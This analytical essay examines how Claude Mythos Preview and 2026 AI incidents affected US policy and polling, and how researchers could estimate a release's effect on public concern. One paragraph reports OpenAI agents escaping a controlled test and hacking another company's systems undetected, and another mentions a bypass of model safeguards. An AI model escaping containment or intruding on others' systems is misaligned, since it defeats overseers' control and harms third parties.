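Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters in the same way. Jain is less sure, and said that anyone who claims to know the political implications is lying.

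## Did Claude Mythos and the incidents of 2026 move officials and the public?

Claude Mythos Preview changed American policy within weeks, although hardly anyone could use it. Americans' poll answers barely changed, though there are some signs of a shift in September, after OpenAI disclosed a serious incident and people at AI companies called for slower development.

### What the administration thought beforehand

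The Trump administration spent its first year undoing Biden's safety measures, starting with his Executive Order 14110. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The White House backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and when that failed to become law, Trump signed an order against such laws that December.

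On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation that would have left companies largely free to build what they liked, so that they could outpace Chinese rivals. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* describes the framework as "accelerationist". Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 18 days later, so we know what the administration thought just before this leap. We rarely know that about the earlier leaps.

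### Officials heard first

Vance was alarmed before the public had heard much about Mythos. The fullest account, the Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026), describes an April call between Vance and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Google and Microsoft. Vance said that models able to find software flaws on their own could start cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, which local governments weren't equipped to handle. He was worried partly because of a White House briefing, which TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports was about Mythos.

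Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with most of the same executives a week before Anthropic's announcement, according to a news report reposted in Awesome Capital's *Axios: Vance, Bessent held AI security talks before Mythos release* (2026). If this was the same call, Vance was reacting to a private preview. In the week of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks and warned them about the cybersecurity risks Mythos posed, according to Fortune (2026).

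The White House then asked Anthropic not to give the model to more organisations, and put the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, in charge of the response. By early May officials were considering a formal process for overseeing the most advanced models. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared it to how the Food and Drug Administration approves new drugs. The idea appalled supporters of the earlier policy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that opposes heavy regulation, told the Journal that copying the drug regulator would "upend" the president's approach.

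| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 March | The White House publishes its framework against heavy regulation |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 21 May | Trump postpones an executive order on frontier AI |
| 2 June | Trump signs a reduced version |
| 5 June | A national security memorandum calls for faster military use of AI |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases two successors, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected organisations |
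| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic withdraws them |
| 26 June | The government lets a selected group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions |

### The order of 2 June

Trump had invited technology executives to watch him sign the order on 21 May, then called off the ceremony. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". David Sacks, until recently his adviser on AI, had phoned him to object. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that a few last-minute calls were enough to stop even a draft that disclaimed any mandatory authority.

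Politico identified three camps in the White House, according to a summary by TechCentral.ie (2026). One wanted light regulation to help American companies compete with China. Another, which included Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, wanted tighter restrictions.

The version Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary scheme under which developers of the most capable models could give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Officials would use classified tests to decide which models the scheme covered. The order also directed agencies to speed up the use of AI in cyber defence. It ruled out compulsory licences or approval before release, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*. An earlier draft had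 reportedly asked for 90 days of access, which was reduced after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

This was weaker than Biden's compulsory reporting rule, and it wasn't new, since OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to voluntary early access in 2024. As Kingdon's theory predicts, officials chose an existing proposal. The policy window also nearly closed within seven weeks, before Trump had signed anything.

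But unlike many supposed responses to AI releases, the order dealt mainly with what the release had made officials worry about, in this case hacking and the protection of critical infrastructure. General unease about AI would not easily explain that emphasis.

### The model's withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with safeguards that passed risky requests to an older, weaker model. Amazon, whose cloud business was an Anthropic launch partner for Mythos Preview, then told Bessent about a way around the safeguards. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. The Commerce Department's directive barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, "including foreign national Anthropic employees" (Anthropic's words, quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s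 Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Anthropic couldn't easily tell which users were foreign, so it shut off access for everyone.

Ten days after ruling out compulsory approval, the administration used its existing export control powers to force a model off the market. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety group FAR.AI, told Axios that "things feel very ad hoc", and Chatham House called the policy volatile. The restrictions lasted 18 days, during which the EU lost the access to Mythos it had just negotiated.

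This reversal makes it hard to say that officials had settled on a new view of AI. *When Models are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026), a lawyer's summary of these weeks, describes the overall result as a patchwork of orders and directives without any general federal regulation. The administration had stopped treating frontier models as something the government should leave alone, but it hadn't decided what to do instead.

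### Why did a model so few people could use have this effect?

Officials already knew that hackers could shut down a hospital, and they had agencies whose job was to prevent such attacks. To worry about Mythos, they only had to believe that AI would make these attacks easier. By contrast, someone who warns about human extinction has to show that the danger exists and then find an official responsible for it.

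Anthropic had also given up sales by holding the model back, which makes a warning more credible than a signature on an open letter does. Because few people had tried Mythos, few could be disappointed by it, as many had been by GPT-5. Ministers and bankers relied on briefings from people who had seen Mythos at its most impressive.

The organizations with access were also well connected, and included the largest technology companies and JPMorgan Chase. Fortune attributes the push for government vetting partly to growing concern among banks, and Amazon could take its worries directly to the Treasury secretary. Officials in Washington might have reacted much less if a thousand obscure researchers had tested the model instead.

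The government feared Mythos but also wanted to use it. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over how it could use the company's AI on classified systems, and had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a first for an American company. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that the arrival of Mythos made officials realise they couldn't shut the company out for long. The Pentagon had told contractors to remove Anthropic's products, but within a month it told them they could ignore the instruction for now, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic's engineers have reportedly helped the National Security Agency use Mythos against foreign adversaries.

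The memorandum of 5 June, which called for faster adoption of AI in national security, came three days after the order on testing. Washington's response that month looks a lot like the race in Tan's model, because officials wanted the prize even as they worried about the danger.

### Was it hype, or a feud with Anthropic?

Some people thought the alarm was overdone. On his podcast, Sacks said people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat". He didn't think it was one, as long as everyone used the new tools to strengthen their security. Some of his former colleagues also feared that the White House was overreacting.

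Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less clear that Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws, so sceptics had reason to doubt Anthropic's most quoted claim, that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. But Vance was worried about attacks, and an attacker has to exploit a flaw as well as find it. The lead was also short enough that, if the trend held, other developers would have caught up by the end of the year whatever the government did to Anthropic.

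Another possible explanation is that officials were already quarrelling with Anthropic and used Mythos as an excuse to punish it. The evidence for this is strongest for the directive of 12 June. Katie Moussouris, a security expert quoted in *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*, said the supposed bypass was "the model working as intended" for cyber defence. She added that people could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same way, yet the government had put no export controls on it. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of an AI coding company, said other models could already find flaws of this kind.

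The quarrel explains much less of what happened in April and May. Vance called in the heads of all the leading companies, and the June order applied to every developer. Mythos even improved relations for a while, since Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to discuss it. Late in June OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. The quarrel probably made the government treat Anthropic more harshly and erratically, but it can't account for the broader change of policy.

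### The polls on either side of Mythos

Quinnipiac University asked Americans in March, shortly before Mythos, and again in September whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. In March, 55% said more harm, and in September 53% did, a difference well within sampling error. The share who said more good was 34% both times, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Five months after Mythos, this question showed no increase in concern.

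The big change in Quinnipiac's series was the 11-point rise over the year before Mythos. The full trends from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) show several other answers souring over the same year:

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |
| The people leading AI development don't represent my interests | 37% | 47% |
| Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |
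| Workers concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | 21% | 30% |
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |

People were using AI more while they grew more negative about it. AI's effect on work may be part of the reason, although answers to YouGov's question about losing a job, hours or pay to AI stayed flat over roughly the same period. None of this can be a response to Claude Mythos, because Anthropic hadn't announced it yet.

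A brief scare after Anthropic's announcement in April could have faded by September, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed people sooner. In February and March 2026, 42% of its 1,330 respondents expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years (*AI Topline*, 2026). Between 16 June and 19 July, 39% of 1,320 respondents did (*AI W38 Topline*, 2026). The second survey began ten weeks after the announcement, while the government was still blocking Anthropic's newest models. The margin of error on the difference is nearly 4 points, so opinion may not have changed at all, but a large rise in worry is very unlikely. Among Democrats, the negative share fell from 47% to 41%.

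Other polls from the summer also found little change. The share of Americans who told Pew in June that they were concerned was within two points of the year before. *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% were worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68% in 2023. That is a small rise for three years that included nearly every major release since GPT-4.

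Semafor reports a sharper change in polling by Bentley University and Gallup, in which nearly four in ten Americans said AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before. Attitudes had improved over the previous two years. But the poll is annual, and judging by Quinnipiac's figures, much of a rise like this could have happened before April.

The public and the administration therefore responded to Mythos very differently. Vance was briefed about water plants and hospitals. Most other people had at best seen a news story about a program they couldn't try, which found faults in software they had never thought about.

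### The incident and the warnings of September

Over the summer, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Neither company knew at first. Many people had imagined something like this, but now a leading developer said it had happened. In the escape Anthropic had reported in April, by contrast, testers had told the model to get out.

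Early in September a researcher left Anthropic because he worried that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) also reports that the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the chance of this happening in the next decade at more than 10%.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development and independent evaluation, and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him, according to Open Magazine's *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development* (2026). Neither man had signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. Anthropic had already called for a global pause in June, but the message became much harder to dismiss as one firm's preoccupation when the heads of two rival companies were saying similar things.

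By the end of the month, Trump and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, were preparing to meet AI executives at the White House. CBS News' *Trump, Johnson to meet with AI execs at White House* (2026) gives these warnings as context for the meeting. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* quotes Vance as saying that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them". In Paris he had treated such requests as a possible trick.

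### Were the companies fearmongering?

Sacks had made that accusation in October 2025, well before Mythos. He said Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic had opposed the ban on state AI laws as "too blunt" and then endorsed a California AI bill, which Sacks's side saw as an attempt to burden smaller competitors. Trump's objection in May was a bit different, because he feared that rules would make America lose its lead over China, which could happen even if every warning were sincere.

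There are reasons to be suspicious of Anthropic's motives. Like the 2023 statement on extinction risk, the warnings also served as advertising, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had given money to a political group that backs candidates who want tighter AI rules. Brad Carson, who helps lead that group, praised the administration's change of direction in May, so his praise isn't independent evidence that Anthropic was right.

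But Anthropic's warnings also did it considerable harm. The government asked it to restrict one model and then made it withdraw two others. On 10 June Amodei had proposed compulsory testing by outside experts for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release. These rules would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, though a large company can afford testing more easily than a small one. A researcher who gives up his job, as Hinton did in 2023, gains nothing obvious from regulatory capture.

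People can distrust AI companies and still believe the warnings. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, told Axios that regulation "should never come from industry" and that the government should have the authority. Most Americans seem to hold a similar view. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but 86% wanted developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. In the same poll, 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

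### Did September move the public more than Mythos?

The Reuters/Ipsos polls give some support to that idea. On 17–20 September, 39% of 1,277 Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. That was the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March, and higher than in any poll taken soon after Mythos. Only 11% said the impact was positive, and the other half were unsure or didn't answer.

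Reuters' headline about a "new high" overstates the change. The series was six months old, and a three-point rise between two polls of this size could easily be chance. Other polling from the same weeks makes the rise more believable. YouGov described American concerns as "rising quickly" in its poll of 18–21 September, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain after a week of warnings.

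The warnings also reached many people. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, while 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. By early October, 64% said AI was developing too fast in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

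These numbers are high, but most have no earlier result from the same question to compare them with. The same is true of Quinnipiac's finding that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Monmouth asked a fairly similar question in January 2023 and got 55%, so concern has probably grown since then. But the two polls were more than three and a half years apart and run by different organisations, so comparing them doesn't show whether the growth came in September.

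Quinnipiac's flat result is the best evidence against a September effect, but the question may not have measured the relevant concern. Someone could become afraid of rogue agents and still expect AI to do the same amount of good and harm in their own daily life. Even after the OpenAI incident, 52% told Quinnipiac they worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

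The timing of the measured rise in concern fits the incidents and insiders' warnings better than it fits Mythos, but the rise is small, and the September events came too close together to separate their effects. They also came just before the midterm elections, when AI was becoming a partisan subject. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, even though the Republican administration had by then been worrying for five months about what Mythos could do.

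## How much of a shift can be credited to one release?

The effect of a release on public concern is the difference between what people said afterwards and what they would have said at the same time without the release. Pollsters can measure only what people said. Doctors testing a drug use a control group to estimate what would have happened without it, but ChatGPT reached most of the world on the same day, so there was no similar group to compare against. Researchers therefore have to guess what people would have said without ChatGPT, and some ways of guessing are much more reliable than others.

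### From a simple comparison to a false date

The weakest method assumes that opinion would have stayed the same without the release. Applied to the Swiss surveys by Baumann and colleagues, it would attribute the whole 6-point rise in outright rejection of AI decisions to ChatGPT, ignoring anything else that may have changed people's views in the 17 months between the surveys.

With a long series of polls, an interrupted time series can at least allow for a trend that was already under way:

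Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ

Yₜ is the share of people who are concerned in month t, and T is the month of the release. Dₜ is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. The coefficients mean the following:

- β₀ is the level of concern at the start of the series.
- β₁ is the monthly trend before the release.
- β₂ is the sudden jump at the release.
- β₃ is the change in the monthly trend afterwards.

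The last term, εₜ, is what the rest of the equation doesn't explain. Suppose concern had been climbing by half a point a month for years. Two polls ten months apart would differ by 5 points, and a simple comparison would attribute all 5 to any release in between. The regression would assign them to β₁ and leave β₂ and β₃ at zero. But if a famous scientist resigned in the same month as the release, the effect of the resignation would also be included in β₂.

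The method also needs frequent measurements. By June 2026 Pew Research Center had asked its question about concern only six times. A regression on those six results would fit equally well whether T was the date of GPT-4's release, the pause letter or the statement on extinction risk, because Pew collected no answers between December 2022 and the end of July 2023.

Social media provides daily data. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied a simplified version of the method to 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about the chatbot. The researchers let the trend in each topic change only at the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases, and kept the changes that appeared in at least half of 100 random resamplings of the posts. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship began to rise soon after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers do not claim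 that the launch caused the rise, which would require more checks and some strong assumptions. Because trends can change only at release dates, the method would also attribute a change caused by a newspaper story to a release.

A stronger method compares answers given the day before and the day after an event that happens to fall during a survey. The two groups have lived through nearly all the same news, so a difference between them probably comes from the event. For example, Ipsos surveyed people in 31 countries from 26 May to 9 June 2023, and the statement on extinction risk came out on 30 May. Anyone who had the date of each interview could compare answers from before and after the statement. This would test the effect of a warning rather than a release, and would capture only the first few days of any effect.

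The comparison also fails if different kinds of people answer early and late. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2023), Pew invited 60 people on the first day of its summer 2023 survey, all of whom had answered earlier surveys within a day. It invited everyone else the next day and sent reminders on 3 and 5 August. The last people to answer therefore probably needed more prompting than the first, and may have cared less about the subject.

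Researchers can also compare people who were more and less exposed to a release:

effect = (change among the more exposed) − (change among the less exposed)

Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes anything that moved both groups equally, provided that they would have changed in parallel without the release. It also removes any effect the release had on everybody. Dubèl and colleagues did something similar when they compared Dutch people who had seen more news about ChatGPT with those who had seen less.

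Subtracting one group's change from another's can give misleading answers when people switch groups. In the summer of 2023, Pew Research Center found that 47% of people who had heard a lot about AI were more concerned than excited, up from 31% the previous December. Among those who had heard a little, the share rose by 19 points to 58%. The subtraction gives 16 − 19 = −3, as if hearing a lot about AI made people less concerned. But many of those who had heard a lot by the summer had heard only a little in December, so the makeup of the groups had changed.

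A researcher can check any of these methods by repeating the analysis with false release dates, chosen from quiet months. If the false dates produce jumps as large as the real date does, the jump at the real date is weak evidence that the release had an effect. With only eleven false dates, the real date would show the largest jump by chance one time in twelve, so a convincing check needs many more false dates.

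### Pew's 14 points

Pew's rise from 38% to 52% is the clearest shift in American opinion that anyone has linked to these releases. Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 people in December. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) gives the results for those people and for the 11,201 who answered the following summer. If both were simple random samples, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a gap produced by chance alone) would be:

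√(0.38 × 0.62 / 11,004 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 11,201) ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 points

Pew weights some people's answers more than others', which makes the result less precise. It reports a margin of error of 1.4 points for each survey, about 1.5 times the 0.93 points for a simple random sample of the same size. Multiplying the standard error of 0.66 by 1.5 raises it to about 1 point.

The rise is therefore about 14 standard errors, and chance rarely produces more than two. The 95% interval runs from roughly 12 to 16 points. Rounding could have added a point to the difference, but that hardly matters. Something made Americans more concerned, and several things could have:

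| Date | What happened between the two surveys |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | ChatGPT reaches an estimated 100 million users |
| February | Microsoft opens Bing Chat; headlines about AI run at four times December's rate |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| 1 May | The *New York Times* reports that Geoffrey Hinton has left Google to warn about AI |
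| 16 May | Sam Altman testifies in the Senate |
| 30 May | Hundreds of experts and executives sign the statement on extinction risk |
| 21 July | Seven companies make safety commitments at the White House |

Let C, G, L and N stand for the points added by ChatGPT, GPT-4, the letters and the news coverage. The two surveys provide a single equation:

C + G + L + N = 14

Pew's figures fit many ways of dividing the 14-point rise among ChatGPT, GPT-4, the letters and the news. For example, ChatGPT could have added 10 points, GPT-4 1, the letters 2 and the news 1, or ChatGPT could have added 1, GPT-4 3, the letters 6 and the news 4.

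More surveys would have helped somewhat. One taken in the eight days between GPT-4's release and the pause letter could have put an upper limit on how much of the rise was due to the letter. But the rise may not be a sum of separate effects from the four causes. Most people learned about the letters from the news, and the pause letter was partly a response to GPT-4. Suppose people became worried only once they had heard of both a powerful new model and an expert who feared it. If either had been missing, there would have been no rise, so each would be responsible for all 14 points and it would make no sense to ask for their separate shares.

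### Changed minds or different people?

Public debate can turn more negative even if nobody changes their mind. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* that this happened on Twitter after ChatGPT's launch. They collected 3.8 million tweets by 1.6 million users between 30 November 2022 and 1 February 2023, and used a language model to classify each as positive, neutral or negative about the chatbot. The model's labels matched a human's on 87% of a test sample. Over the whole period, 51.0% of the tweets were neutral and 30.6% were positive.

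The researchers also had the model infer users' jobs from their profiles. People in jobs that require programming tended to join the discussion early, while those whose jobs depend on writing joined later and were less often positive. A made-up example shows what this can do to the total:

| Group | Users in week 1 | Positive | Users in week 8 | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
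| Writers | 20 | 4 | 120 | 24 |
| Everyone | 100 | 44 (44%) | 200 | 64 (32%) |

Half the programmers and a fifth of the writers are positive in both weeks, yet the overall positive share falls by 12 points. Someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that opinion of ChatGPT was getting worse.

The evidence for this is decent but incomplete. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), a user's average score was about 0.001 lower for each day later that they joined, or about 0.06 lower after two months. Late joiners were therefore less positive, but it's unclear whether early users kept their views, because Rauchfleisch and colleagues report no test that follows the same users over time. They also say that their data can't establish causes.

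The tweets also show how easily something other than a release can affect sentiment. On 10 December a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and many writers, editors and art directors replied angrily. A weekly chart would show a dip in sentiment less than two weeks after the launch, which would be easy to mistake for a reaction to the chatbot itself.

A change in who answered can't explain the rise Pew found, because Pew surveys a standing panel. In the summer of 2023 it invited all 12,932 active members, and 11,201 answered. Only 571 of those invited had joined that year, so at least 10,630 of those who answered were already members the previous December, unless some had left and returned. Only 1,444 of the people invited in December failed to complete that survey, so at least 9,186 people, or 82% of the summer sample, answered both times.

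If none of the 82% who answered both surveys had changed their answer, the share of concerned people among the other 18% would have had to be nearly 80 points higher than among the people they replaced. Weighting makes this calculation rough, but many repeat respondents clearly changed their minds. The overlap should also make the real standard error smaller than 1 point, because comparing people with themselves removes some of the random variation.

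It should be possible to find out whose views changed. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 158*, a page of downloadable surveys, says that Pew eventually publishes individual answers from much of its research. Pew's *Codebook and Instructions for Working with American Trends Panel Data* (2018) says that each respondent has an identifier that links one survey to the next. It also says that the weights are mostly designed for single surveys, so anyone who links two would need to construct new ones. Linking them would show whether the newly worried were already uneasy in December, but not which event worried them.

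### Do advances drive searches, or the other way round?

*Coupled-NeuralHP*, the 2026 statistical model that uses 20 search terms, attempts to test direction as well as timing. It covers the United States from January 2014 to December 2023. It measures advances in AI by the number of patent documents published each month in eight areas, such as speech and computer vision.

The index of public response combines Google searches for the 20 terms. It puts the terms on a common scale and takes the weighted sum that captures as much of their joint variation as possible. This "first component" accounts for 58.8% of the variance, so the index leaves out about two-fifths. The omitted part includes a second component, accounting for another 13.1%, which matters here because it separates the later surge in searches about generative AI and its governance from earlier patterns.

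The model can include an effect of patents on later searches, of searches on later patents, or both. Including the effect of searches made forecasts of 2023 patents worse, so the results don't support the idea that public interest leads to more patents. But patents usually come out long after the work behind them, so a surge of interest in 2022 could hardly have shown up in patents by 2023.

The evidence for the opposite direction, from patents to searches, is weaker than it would appear from the model's one-way structure. Removing that link left the error in forecasting searches unchanged at 0.295. A separate part of the model did most of that forecasting, using the previous month's searches, recent patents and the time of year. Removing patents from that part raised the error only to 0.316, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if patents did predict searches, growing investment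 in AI could have increased patents first and searches later.

A patent count also can't capture a launch like ChatGPT's. The study looked for the launch's effect separately, with a false-date check that tested whether splitting the data at each month of 2022 improved the model's fit. Four of the 12 months contained a milestone. Splitting at February, when nothing notable had happened, gave the best fit, and the month of ChatGPT's launch ranked 11th.

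This result is better read as a failure to find a ChatGPT effect than as evidence that there was none. The score mixes patents with searches, and the patents lowered November's rank. On searches alone, November comes fifth and December second, just behind January. ChatGPT launched on 30 November, so December was its first full month, yet the check counts December as one of the quiet months. The 12 months of data after each false date also include some of the period after ChatGPT's launch.

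### Following a decision through the files

Governments make too few decisions for most of these methods to work, so political scientists instead use process tracing to study a single case. They list the steps an explanation requires, work out what evidence each step should have left, and look for it. They do the same for rival explanations.

The claim that GPT-4 turned the British government towards frontier AI in 2023 is true only if someone close to Rishi Sunak learned what the model could do, concluded that the danger had grown, and advised him to change course. He must also have changed the plan because of that advice.

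A claim fails what political scientists call a "hoop test" if evidence it requires is missing, but passing the test proves little. For GPT-4 to have caused the change in Sunak's language in May, his advisers had to know about it beforehand. The claim passes easily, since practically everyone in government had heard of GPT-4 by May. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would nearly settle the matter if found, but whose absence proves little. One example would be a note to Sunak, written between 14 and 21 March, before the pause letter, that recommended a new purpose for the taskforce and gave GPT-4 as the reason.

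What matters is how much more likely a document would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A minister who mentioned ChatGPT in a speech in 2023 would probably have done so either way. These records would be more informative:

- dated drafts of the taskforce's terms between April and June 2023, with the edits and the names of those who made them
- officials' written advice to ministers, including the options they rejected
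- diaries and minutes that show who briefed Sunak, and when
- any earlier draft of the same measures, which would count against the claim

Hardly any of this is public. The evidence about Britain and the United States is mostly press releases, speeches and interviews, in which officials gave the reasons they wanted people to hear. The EU's AI Act is much better documented, because its drafts show what changed after ChatGPT. South Korea's plan after AlphaGo would be worth re-examining, because a draft from before the March 2016 match would show how much of the plan the match inspired.

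Even complete records from Britain would explain only one decision. Sunak had a personal interest in technology, and another prime minister might have read the same advice and done nothing. The United States is not a fully independent second case, because both governments were talking to the same companies.

The closest thing to a repeated test is the Trump administration's response to DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview. It moved towards oversight of frontier models only after Mythos, which is evidence against the idea that any major release is enough to change policy. But Mythos differed from the other two in several ways, including the skills it displayed, who could use it and how its maker presented it, so it is hard to tell what prompted the change.

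### A study for the next release

Researchers could estimate a release's effect much better next time if they started before it came out. They would first publish the exact survey questions, the planned analysis, and a rule for which releases count, based on gains in test scores rather than press coverage. Developers seldom give much notice, so the survey would have to run all year.

A panel the size of Pew's, with roughly 13,000 members, could be large enough to detect a shift after a single release. The researchers would divide it at random into four groups and survey one group each week, asking the same questions every time. Chance would then determine who answered just before a release and who answered just after. At Pew's usual response rate, about 2,800 people would respond each week. Comparing the first week after a release with the four weeks before it would have an 80% chance of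 detecting a real change of about 4.5 points. Smaller changes would take longer to confirm, and other events during that time could also have changed opinion. The researchers would use the year's other weeks as false release dates for comparison.

Being asked about AI every month might itself make people worry, so some members should answer only once.

In the first days after the release, the researchers would also randomly assign some of the panel to four groups. The first would see a demonstration of the new model, the second would read an expert's warning, the third would get both and the fourth would get neither. Experiments so far have tested use of AI and arguments about it separately, on different people with different questions. In this design, the demonstration's effect would be the difference in concern between the first and fourth groups, and the warning's effect would be the difference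 between the second and fourth. If the two together raised concern by more than the sum of their separate effects, the effects of the leap and the warning would depend on each other, and researchers could not use any poll to divide the credit between them.

To study the effect on policy, researchers would need a few governments to let them deposit dated drafts under seal and interview the same officials every few months, with publication years later. This access would probably be the hardest part of the study to arrange. Without it, the study could explain a change in public concern but not a change in the law.

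The weekly survey could separate the effect of a release from the effect of warnings that came a week or more later, as the pause letter did after GPT-4. When a company announced both on the same day, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, only the random groups could separate the two effects, and the researchers would have to reach the people in those groups before they heard the news.
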